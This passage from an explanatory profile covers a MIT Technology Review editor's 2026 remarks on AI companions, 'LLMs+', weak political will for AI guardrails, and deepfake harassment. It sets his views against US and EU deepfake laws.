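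According to Maher, Firth also said that over 70% of American teenagers now use AI companions. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, which found that 72% had tried one at least once and about half used one regularly. Either Firth or Maher seems to have counted everyone who had tried one as a current user.

### Guardrails, regulation and AI risk

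On 21 April 2026 Firth and Nordrum presented the magazine's first list of ten things that matter in AI in a 20-minute session. MIT Technology Review's *Exclusive First Look* (2026) describes the session as the work of its AI team. In a joint interview at the same conference, TechTarget's *Q&A* (2026), Firth said the item that stood out to him was "LLMs+", a term the magazine had coined for whatever comes after large language models. Three of its editors and reporters had been looking at different possible successors, and the more they talked, the more each one appeared to be "bolted on" to a language model. Firth evidently didn't expect language models to be replaced soon.

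The interviewer then asked whether AI was advancing faster than its guardrails. Nordrum said yes. Firth replied that it seemed "relatively easy to put guardrails on lots of these things" but that political will was missing. He pointed to lobbying and political pressure from technology companies. He said Europe was regulating chatbots and deepfakes, but that this was "sort of meaningless in global terms" because most of the companies are American. He didn't expect anyone to want to do what was needed.

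Firth was most definite about deepfakes, which he called "targeted harassment". The magazine had covered their use against women, including by former boyfriends, for years before the current boom. He thought people had had plenty of warning about what would happen if nobody acted, and that it was now happening.

Firth is probably right that a company can stop its own image generator from undressing people. The problem is much harder with open models, because users can alter them. His list also included China's growing output of open models. He seems too gloomy about the law. The United States made it a federal crime in 2025 to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month, and EU rules cover American companies that sell there.

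These remarks are about people using AI to do harm, and his warning about addictive games is about harm to users. No known article, talk or social media post gives his view on Hinton's larger fear, that machines more capable than people might take control, or on whether AI companies should slow down. In MIT Technology Review's press release for the April list, he describes the ten items as things that his reporters "are excited and worried about". One of the ten is public resistance to AI, but he was describing his reporters' interests and didn't say whether he sympathised with the protesters.
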